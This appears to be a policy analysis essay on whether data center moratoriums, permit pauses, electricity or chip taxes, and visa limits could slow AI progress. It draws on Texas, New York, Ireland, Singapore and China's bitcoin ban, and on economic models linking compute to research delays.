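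In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT received 225 new requests from large users in one year, too many to study one at a time. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* describes ERCOT's new system, which reviews projects in batches and can approve part of a request. A developer that asks for 500 megawatts might get 100 at first and the rest after ERCOT has upgraded the transmission lines.

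Equipment is also scarce. Generation step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output for long-distance transmission, take more than three years on average to arrive. The shortage delays new plants for the grid and can delay large private plants that data centers might use instead.

Forecasters disagree about how much these limits will hold back construction. IIR Energy, a market research firm, expects about 37 gigawatts of data centers to start operating in 2027, while SynMax, a firm that monitors construction, expects a total in the low 20s. SynMax says builders had not begun clearing land for about 20 of IIR Energy's 37 gigawatts by August 4. The median project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a typical project begun that day would finish in February 2028. SemiAnalysis thinks claims of widespread delay are exaggerated, though it reports that one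 site for Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline.

Building data centers also takes workers, above all electricians, whose apprenticeships in the United States usually last four or five years. Electricians are in much the same position as Marshall's plasterers. Suppose a one-gigawatt site employs 2,000 of them for two years at $150,000 a year each. They would cost $600 million, or 1.6 percent of the owner's $38 billion upfront spending. Doubling their pay would add another 1.6 percent, much less than a year's delay would cost. Higher pay can attract electricians from housing and factory construction, but it cannot quickly increase their total number. A government that restricted the supply of building workers to slow AI would probably slow home building first.

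### Moratoriums in Congress and New York

The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would go further than any American limit now in force. It would stop the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a law that expressly ends the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced on June 24, also covers expansions of existing data centers, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

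Congress would have to meet demanding conditions before lifting the moratorium: measures to prevent job losses, protection against higher utility bills, a ban on subsidies, and local power to approve projects (Oladimeji, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections (Converge Digest).

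PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Congress has not passed it. The idea has since gained support in both parties. In November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged fellow Republicans to act on a moratorium before they lose their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley also sponsors a bill that would make data centers supply their own power. That would protect other customers' electricity bills, but it could help companies build if they have turbines and would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection.

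New York has the first statewide halt on large new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered it on July 14 for up to a year while officials study data centers' effects on energy, water, air and noise. It covers proposed sites of at least 50 megawatts unless the state had already accepted certain permit applications as complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. Legislators have since passed a bill with stricter rules, which was on its way to Hochul on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

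### The Texas pause

The halt in Texas affected far more planned capacity. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until they had audited the projects in the queue, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the record peak on the Texas grid, according to Dykema's *Is Texas Still Open for Data Center Business?* (2026). Data centers already in operation could keep operating as before, Linklaters notes. In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported.

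Texas struggled to enforce Abbott's pause on permitting data centers. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. These included at least six permits that builders need before clearing and grading land, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). The environmental agency suspended those permits and later shut down its automated filing system. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that regulators also conceded they had no explicit authority over data centers' effects on communities and would rely on voluntary statements from developers.

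Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about community impacts, and the agency resumed reviewing permits. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) says ERCOT will report its full findings on December 10, and regulators will discuss them a week later. The pause in environmental permitting lasted less than eight weeks, which is short compared with the 18 months it takes to build a typical data center.

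Restrictions on the Texas grid may also encourage companies to leave it. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that state regulators ruled in July that, in an emergency, they could make a data center with its own generator cut its demand by more than that generator's capacity. A data center with no grid connection would avoid such orders. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, argues that efforts to control large users have pushed developers towards off-grid power. It reports that nearly half of the gas-plant capacity proposed in Texas would supply data centers directly.

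### Local bans and the courts

By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, DCD reports. Oregon's governor asked the state environmental regulator to pause permits, which amounts to a state moratorium (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). But Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, and Memphis chose a short pause over a one-year ban (Building Design+Construction 2026, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*).

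These bans have delayed few projects so far. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported on a SemiAnalysis review of projects in places with local bans. Of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned there, only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. A ban may cause no delay because it doesn't cover the site, the project already has its permit, or the ban expires before construction would have begun.

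The delayed projects equal about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. That forecast is about 15 gigawatts higher than SynMax's, so uncertainty about ordinary delays is more than six times as large as the effect of the bans. However, the audit leaves out the Texas permit pause and cannot count projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

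Developers can also challenge a ban in court. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, which makes temporary moratoriums easier to defend. A flat refusal can be riskier. In 2025 Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data center, and the developer sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled within weeks, and OpenAI and Oracle then announced a campus of more than a gigawatt there. A small town may be unable to afford a lawsuit, even one it has a reasonable chance of winning.

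### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they were using about 7 percent of its electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022 but kept strict limits, and in 2023 it gave four applicants permission for a total of about 80 megawatts. Much of the demand moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia, which had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024, companies had built, started or planned well over a gigawatt there. The pause was not the only cause of this growth, since Johor also had cheap land and the AI boom had begun. Johor's government later began rejecting applications too.

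Ireland's regulator tightened the rules for connecting data centers to the grid in November 2021, and the grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it would accept no new ones around Dublin until 2028. But many companies already had connection contracts, and electricity use by Irish data centers rose from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7 in 2024, although it grew more slowly each year. Some developers arranged gas supplies to generate their own power. In December 2025 the regulator made new grid connections possible again for data centers that provide generation or storage to match their demand.

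Amsterdam's pause was shorter. The city and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centers in July 2019, and about a year later Amsterdam began allowing limited growth in chosen areas. In 2022 the Dutch government imposed a nine-month national halt on sites larger than 10 hectares that used at least 70 megawatts, then made the restriction permanent. It exempted two areas in the north where Google and Microsoft already had campuses. Meta gave up a planned site in Zeewolde that year after political opposition. Meta was also planning a data center in Spain, but that is weak evidence that the Dutch project moved there, because a company of its size builds in many countries at once.

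In Dublin, data centers that already had contracts kept growing for years after the limit began. In Singapore, companies had an alternative site within an hour's drive. A limit covering the whole United States would leave fewer such alternatives, but companies would have a much stronger reason to look for them.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of a computing industry moving abroad. Miners use specialised chips to compete at solving numerical puzzles, and the winner of each round earns new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had about 46 percent of the world's mining power in April 2021. In May the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provincial authorities closed the mines.

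World mining power fell by about half between mid-May and early July, then returned to its old level by December. The American share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent. Some miners secretly stayed in China. The Cambridge estimates show China's share falling to zero in July and returning to about a fifth by September, probably because miners had been hiding their location. Estimates of the world total are more reliable than estimates of location because observers can infer the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles.

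Mining power was back at its old level in December, but that was still about 20 percent below where it would have been with growth of 50 percent a year. The price of bitcoin also rose to a record in November 2021, which gave miners an unusually strong incentive to reinstall their machines. The ban might have done more lasting damage if prices had been falling.

Bitcoin's design encouraged the recovery. The system adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles about every two weeks so that miners together earn new coins at a steady rate. When the Chinese machines went offline, the puzzles became easier, and every remaining miner earned more coins for the same electricity. AI has no such mechanism, though a shortage of computing power would raise the rent that foreign data centers could charge.

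Mining machines are also easier to move than the chips used to train frontier models. A miner can put them in a shed or shipping container with fans, a power supply and an ordinary internet connection, and can switch them off when power is expensive. Frontier training chips need fast links to thousands of others, and the newest usually need liquid cooling. A data center's owner also cannot ship the building and its power equipment abroad.

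Electricity is most of the cost of running a bitcoin mining machine but only a small part of the cost of an AI data center. AI companies would therefore probably relocate more slowly than bitcoin miners did, but they could move to places where electricity is too expensive for miners.

### Would a national ban slow AI?

Critics of a national ban say that existing data centers would keep running and companies would move their chips from customers to research. Companies could make this shift only once. A laboratory that split its compute evenly between customers and research would double its research compute by turning away every customer. That gain equals less than eight months of growth in the world's stock of AI compute at the 2025 rate, and the laboratory would lose the revenue that pays for its research.

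Newer chips are a more lasting way around a ban. Epoch AI has estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year. If American data centers drew a fixed amount of power but kept replacing their chips on schedule, their computing could still grow by about that much each year, though this is far less than the tripling in 2025. The ban's effect therefore depends heavily on whether "upgrading" in the Sanders bill includes putting new chips in an existing building, and equally on whether companies could finish sites already under construction. If they could, new capacity would keep opening for a year or more after the ban began.

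Another objection is that construction would move abroad. The amount of leakage depends on how much other countries could build. Suppose the United States would have built three-quarters of the new capacity, in line with its share of existing AI compute, and a ban stopped all of it:

| Construction in other countries | World construction compared with no ban | American loss that reappears abroad |
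|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Down 75% | None |
| Doubles | Down 50% | 33% |
| Triples | Down 25% | 67% |
| Quadruples | No change | 100% |

Other countries would find it hard to quadruple their construction within a year or two, because they buy turbines and transformers from many of the same suppliers as the United States. But American orders would stop, freeing equipment for foreign buyers, and chips would become cheaper for them too. Over five years, most of the construction could plausibly move abroad if nothing prevented it.

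The bill's export restrictions are meant to prevent relocation. Because American companies design most of the leading chips, the restrictions would make a ban on buildings more like a limit on the world's chip supply. This makes the bill a more serious attempt to slow AI than the local bans, but also harder to carry out. Allied governments would have to pass similar laws or lose access to the chips, and China would continue to make its own.

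China is also the main concern of critics who say rivals would catch up. If China started with a third of America's computing power and doubled it every year while American compute stopped growing, it would catch up in about 19 months. If new chips let American compute grow by 40 percent a year, it would take about three years. The doubling is an assumption, and controls on chipmaking equipment may keep China's growth slower than that. A one-year ban would therefore shrink the American lead in compute but probably not eliminate it, while an indefinite ban eventually would. The objection is strong against a long ban by one country but much weaker if China joined the ban.

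Some critics warn that computing power would jump suddenly when the ban ends, because companies could spend the ban buying land, securing power and designing better chips, then build very quickly. Construction bottlenecks would probably keep them from catching up completely, since electricians would have taken other jobs and turbine makers that lost orders would have delayed expanding their factories. The potential jump would be largest if the ban covered chips but not power, because companies could build power plants and the shells of data centers during the ban and would need only to install chips afterwards.

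The political objection to a ban is that it would associate AI safety with the left and with weak complaints about water use, making later regulation harder to pass. Since the bill was announced in March, the Republican governor of Texas has paused grid approvals and a Republican senator has called for a moratorium, so the idea is no longer confined to the left. But support from voters worried about electricity bills may be shallow, because lower bills would satisfy them even if construction continued.

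Supporters reply that AI research itself needs growing amounts of compute, so a ban would delay progress even if existing data centers kept running. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments supports their claim about research compute. The length of the delay is less certain, and some critics expect a one-year freeze to set back new capabilities by only a few months.

The value of that time also depends on how people use it. Brookings argues that moratoriums work only if officials spend them gathering data and cooperating with industry and residents. New York's order gives its agencies a list of studies and a deadline. The Sanders bill would instead put pressure on AI companies by stopping them from building until Congress passed a law. That would give them a reason to accept regulation, but also to lobby for the weakest law that would end the ban.

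## From less compute to slower research

Simple models of AI research suggest that freezing a laboratory's compute for a year would delay new capabilities by anywhere from under two months to a full year. Much of the difference comes from how many chips companies can switch on when the freeze ends.

### What a company would cut first

A company that loses some of its compute can usually still train its next model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI had lost 7 percent of that compute, it could have kept every final run at full size by cutting the compute for its other research by less than 8 percent.

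A company that gave training a larger share of its compute could look unaffected for some time. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a company could keep multiplying its training compute by five each year for another year or two this way, even if its total compute grew more slowly. If total compute grew 2.2 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the time, a 10 percent training share would have to rise to about half after two years and to more than 100 percent after three. The size of the newest models is therefore a poor early sign of whether a restriction is working.

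Compute also moves easily between research projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among the training workloads it analyzed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the next week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A rule against one kind of research mostly moves compute to another kind, whereas a loss of total compute forces the company to cut some of its work.

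If the company gives up experiments, its progress slows later, because experiments produce the methods that future models use. This may slow companies behind the frontier less. Denain and Wu suggest that these companies can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the searching. MiniMax fits this suggestion because it spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai does not clearly fit.

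### Turning lost compute into lost months

Gan's model of a frontier laboratory offers a way to estimate the delay. It covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to research on new capabilities. Capability advances at the rate

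φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when AI has reached capability F. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. Better models also speed up research, so at the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

Since φ depends only on the capability reached, the laboratory must accumulate a fixed total of √(xK) to finish, however it spreads this over time. We call this total its research effort, and define one unit as the effort a laboratory on the normal path completes in the first 12 months. That laboratory's rate of effort doubles every year, so by month t it has completed 2^(t/12) − 1 units. The whole 18 months of work therefore requires 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units.

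Gan calculates that a laboratory that used half as much research compute throughout would finish 4.1 months late. The other cases in the table are illustrative and apply the same equation to different losses. Each freeze begins in month 0, and the laboratory keeps half of its compute in research.

| Case | Effort completed by month 12 | Month of finishing | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 1.00 | 18.0 | 0 |
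| 7% less compute throughout | 0.96 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the research compute throughout | 0.71 | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 12-month freeze, then growth resumes from the frozen level | 0.69 | 25.1 | 7.1 |
| 12-month freeze, then compute jumps back to trend | 0.69 | 19.8 | 1.8 |

The permanent loss of 7 percent of compute is close to what a developer with a fixed budget would lose under the 12-cent electricity tax. It slows research by less than 4 percent and delays it by about 12 days. Representative Salinas's one-cent tax would reduce such a developer's compute by 0.8 percent and delay research by about a day and a half. These delays assume that the company cuts compute for research and customers by the same percentage. In Gan's example, customers use 45 percent of the compute, so the company could absorb the 7 percent loss without slowing research by giving customers 16 percent less compute.

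A freeze causes little delay while it lasts. The laboratory completes 0.69 units of effort in the frozen year instead of the normal 1, and it would have done its fastest research later anyway. But compute would normally have quadrupled in that year, so if growth resumes from the frozen level, the laboratory has only a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had at every later date. Its research at any given capability then proceeds at half the normal pace, which causes most of the seven-month delay.

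These results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested well. If the pace of research were proportional to compute rather than to its square root, the freeze followed by normal growth would cause a delay of about 10 months. If the pace rose only with the 0.3 power of compute, the delay would be under five months. Both calculations keep the 18-month period and the same growth in compute. The model also describes a period in which AI already does much of the research, so it is a less reliable guide to a freeze that begins earlier.

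### Chips in the warehouse

A laboratory whose compute was frozen for a year would have to quadruple it at once to return immediately to trend. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Quadrupling that would take another 5.7 gigawatts, about as much as all the data center capacity that came online in 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the computer hardware alone would cost about $170 billion.

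The company would also have to leave the chips idle, for six months on average if it bought them at a steady rate during the freeze. At a depreciation rate of 28 percent a year, they would lose about 15 percent of their value in that time, or roughly $26 billion. The company would also need buildings and power ready for them. It might accept all this to avoid falling behind its rivals, but lenders might not.

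Partial stockpiling seems more plausible. If the laboratory could only double its compute when the freeze ended, and normal growth then resumed, Gan's equation gives a delay of 4.2 months. Companies could stockpile chips during a freeze on data center construction, as long as chip factories kept running, but a limit on chip production would prevent this.

The same reasoning applies if a government stops research but lets companies keep building. If the laboratory did no capability research for 12 months while its compute quadrupled, then returned to its usual allocation, it would finish only 5.2 months late. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that after the year's wait, the laboratory could follow its original path using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The construction freeze causes a longer delay, 7.1 months if growth resumes from the frozen level,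 even though research continues throughout.

Growing stocks of compute could also undermine an international agreement to pause research. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused research. Two years into a pause, if both countries keep adding compute, it could catch up in less than six months. The leader therefore has less time to discover and respond to a secret breach as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, the agreement can no longer sustain itself after about 19 months. If both countries also stopped adding compute, compute growth would not shorten the time the leader has to respond.

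### Forecasts that follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts longer delays. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the compute used to develop AI also grew exponentially.

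In their theory, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which researchers improve by running experiments. Let A be that efficiency and E the compute used for experiments. Algorithms improve at a proportional rate given by

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A can keep growing at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A's steady growth rate is λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon eventually halve too.

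Suppose a policy makes compute double each year instead of tripling. In this theory, the time horizon would then grow 37 percent more slowly, and a milestone three years away on the old trend would take about four years and nine months. A one-time loss of 7 percent of compute, with compute still tripling each year, would eventually delay each milestone by less than a month. A tax that removes a small, fixed share of compute therefore matters much less than a restriction that slows its growth.

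A one-year freeze followed by normal growth would shift the whole path of compute by a year, eventually delaying every later milestone by the same amount. Gan's model gives a delay of seven months because the laboratory reaches the end before the full effect appears. If the normal path took 36 months instead of 18, its delay would rise to about 10 months. The two theories also agree that if stockpiles let compute return to trend after the freeze, algorithms would gradually catch up and the delay would shrink.

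Whitfill and colleagues applied their theory to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. They projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate by 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the time before AI reaches them falls in the period of slow growth.

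Part of the theory was tested by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly 2.8. This relationship was fairly steady over four orders of magnitude but weakened slightly at the highest levels of compute. If returns to compute do diminish, slower compute growth causes even longer delays, and the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

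This test supports the link between training compute and ability, but not the link the theory assumes between experiments and better algorithms. The theory also assumes that a shortage of researchers never limits progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, provided that staff numbers kept growing as before.

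The growth of compute could slow without any new tax or ban. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using its results. On the earlier trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. A government restriction would then add less delay. Anthropic shows little sign of such a slowdown yet. According to Gan, its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026.

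### Whether better algorithms need more compute

If researchers could keep finding better algorithms with small experiments, a compute shortage would slow progress much less than these forecasts imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they could. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and surveyed other research, but could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

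Much of the remainder came from algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older network, the LSTM. Its advantage over the LSTM is modest in small models but very large in big ones. A company with less compute would therefore have gained less from the same discovery, and might have had trouble recognizing its importance from small tests.

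This evidence relies heavily on one design change, and the next important idea may work equally well at every size. DeepSeek's progress also shows that researchers with relatively few chips can find valuable improvements. But it seems unlikely that algorithms would keep improving as fast if compute stopped growing.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A laboratory short of compute might hire more researchers to choose its experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labor can replace research compute (the elasticity of substitution), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute.

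The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which means that they replace each other easily. The second estimate uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at the scale of its largest models, instead of the amount of compute. It is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that researchers and these experiments hardly replace each other.

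How easily compute appears to replace researchers depends on whether we treat the input to research as calculations or as experiments on full-sized models. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of its old level, while frontier models grow to need 100 times as many calculations. A full-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that laboratories spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If calculations are the input, laboratories are buying much more of something that became cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. But if the input is full-sized experiments, they are spending more on something that became more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

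The data cannot settle which description is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most of them, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This could bias both estimates if the true fraction varied, though not if it was constant at some other value. The assumption is especially awkward for the second estimate, because it implies that every laboratory could always run the same number of full-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

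The first estimate also depends heavily on data and method. It falls to about 1.5 with only data since 2020, and to 0.9 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. An elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of one input eventually limits what more of the other can achieve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula with an elasticity of exactly 1. Progress in software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI. The exponent on compute is close to the one-half in Gan's model. Suppose a laboratory has only a quarter of its normal research compute, as it would after the frozen year, and the same researchers:

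| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 38% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 0 | 75% |

(The first row uses the earlier formula for a cut in supply, with an initial share of 0.45 for compute.) Losing three-quarters of the compute is harmful even when researchers are good substitutes. The elasticity matters more for whether the laboratory can recover by adding researchers. With an elasticity of zero, doubling their number would not help.

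### Pay, visas and the supply of researchers

Governments could also try to slow AI by making researchers more expensive or harder to hire. Staff account for at most 30 percent of Anthropic's costs, and many of them do not do research, so even a 10 percent tax on researchers' pay would raise the company's total costs by less than 3 percent.

Leading researchers might pay much of such a tax themselves. They take years to train, and laboratories compete intensely for those with experience of large models. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million over several years. Much of this pay is scarcity rent, like the profits of chip companies in a shortage. A researcher on several million dollars a year would probably stay in the field after a 10 percent pay cut.

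The US government can also raise the cost of researchers through visas. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was abroad. The visa initially lasts up to three years, so the fee comes to about $33,000 a year, or 3 percent of a researcher's pay at $1 million a year. If a tenth of a laboratory's staff needed these visas and everyone earned about $1 million, the fee would add at most 0.1 percent to the laboratory's total costs. A university or small start-up would find the fee much harder to pay.

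Limiting the number of visas could have a larger effect, because a laboratory cannot avoid the limit by paying more. Companies already face a cap of 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, allocated by lottery, although exceptional researchers can apply for other visas. American AI relies heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

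Tadepalli's formula implies that a 10 percent cut in research labor would slow software progress by 5.6 percent, and that a 10 percent cut in research compute would slow it by 4.6 percent. But researchers are much easier to relocate than data centers. A researcher who cannot get an American visa can join Google DeepMind in London, work remotely with chips in Texas, or join a Chinese competitor. A visa limit would therefore slow American laboratories more than frontier progress worldwide. The supply of human researchers also matters less as AI takes over some of their work.

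### When AI does part of the research

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher's AI use costs as much as the $100,000 visa fee in about eight months.

An agent's workday is not equal to a person's. Between February and July, people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that agents successfully completed, among those that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents are improving quickly, though. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report on tasks that agents completed without help:

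| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

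AI agents run on chips, so a loss of compute reduces both the number of experiments and the labor available to design them. In Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory that kept its human researchers but lost three-quarters of its research compute would do 46 percent less research. If AI agents did all the work and their number also fell by three-quarters, it would do 75 percent less. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because many agents working at once duplicate each other's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model.

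Tadepalli argues that compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration. But if AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more compute. After allowing for that additional compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute.

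People can remain a bottleneck even when agents are plentiful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if agents can help with only some parts of research, compute for running more of them becomes less useful unless the number of people also grows. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish.

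If AI could do everything that researchers do, a limit on compute might slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could then find further improvements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this feedback can lead to explosive growth with a fixed number of chips if labor can easily replace compute and new ideas do not become too hard to find. If labor cannot replace compute, a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back even an unlimited number of AI researchers, unless each discovery made the next one substantially easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A compute limit imposed before AI could do all the research would at least delay when this feedback could begin.

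## Steering AI research through its inputs

Some people who worry about AI want AI companies to do more safety research and less capability research. A tax on electricity or chips is a clumsy way to achieve this. It raises the cost of serving customers, capability research and safety research by the same percentage, because all three run on the same chips. The mix changes only if a company cuts one use more readily than the others. The company might well cut safety research first, because that work brings in little revenue and may do little to help it beat its rivals.

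### Aiming a tax at the harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a factory will produce too much smoke if its neighbors bear the harm. A tax equal to the harm from each extra unit of smoke corrects this. The tax should apply to the smoke and not to the factory's coal or products, because a tax on those would not reward the owner for installing a filter. Economists call this rule the targeting principle.

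A second argument against taxing inputs comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government raising revenue should generally tax what consumers buy rather than firms' inputs. Suppose a firm can make a product with $100 of compute and $100 of labor, or with $60 of compute and $150 of labor. It chooses the first method, which is $10 cheaper. A 50 percent tax on compute raises the cost of the first method to $250 and the second to $240, so the firm switches, and the government collects $30. A $30 tax on the product would have raised the same amount, but the firm would have kept the cheaper method and paid $230 in total, $10 less than under the input tax.

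The result assumes that the government can tax consumer goods and pure profits as it likes, and that production harms nobody else. If using compute does harm others, switching methods may be worthwhile. In the example, the firm uses $40 less compute at an extra cost of $10, which is worthwhile if each dollar of compute does more than 25 cents of harm to others.

A government may also have reason to tax an input to help workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) found that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.

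Someone worried about dangerous AI would ideally target the danger each project adds, but nobody can measure it. The usual reply to the targeting principle is that a measurable input may be the best target available in such cases. Diamond showed in 1973 that when a single tax has to cover several uses, the best rate is the average harm, with more weight on the uses that fall most when the price rises.

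Suppose that $100 of compute does outsiders $20 of harm when used for capability research, brings them $40 of benefit when used for safety research, and has no effect on them when used to serve customers. In Gan's model of a frontier laboratory, capability research takes 50 percent of compute, serving customers 45 percent and safety research 5 percent. If all three uses respond equally to price, the best uniform tax is 0.5 × $20 − 0.05 × $40, or $8 per $100 of compute. If competition makes the company only half as willing to cut capability research as the other two uses, the best tax falls to $4. The less willing companies are to cut the harmful use, the larger the share of any tax-induced cut in compute that comes from other uses.

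### Six possible tax bases

Faivre and Cen advise choosing a tax base that is close to the harm, easy to verify and within the taxpayer's power to reduce. No base for an AI tax does well on all three.

| Tax base | What the tax encourages | How to measure the base | How companies can avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Efficient chips and cooling | Meters | Build elsewhere, or generate power on site if only grid power counts |
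| Reserved grid capacity | Steady, predictable demand | Utility contracts | Reserve less and use generators at peak times |
| Chips | Keeping old chips longer | Sales and import records | Rent chips in another country |
| Compute used | Algorithms that need fewer calculations | Cloud providers' records | Own the data center, if only rented compute counts |
| Tokens | Shorter answers | Customers' bills and audits | Count text differently, or run an open model privately |
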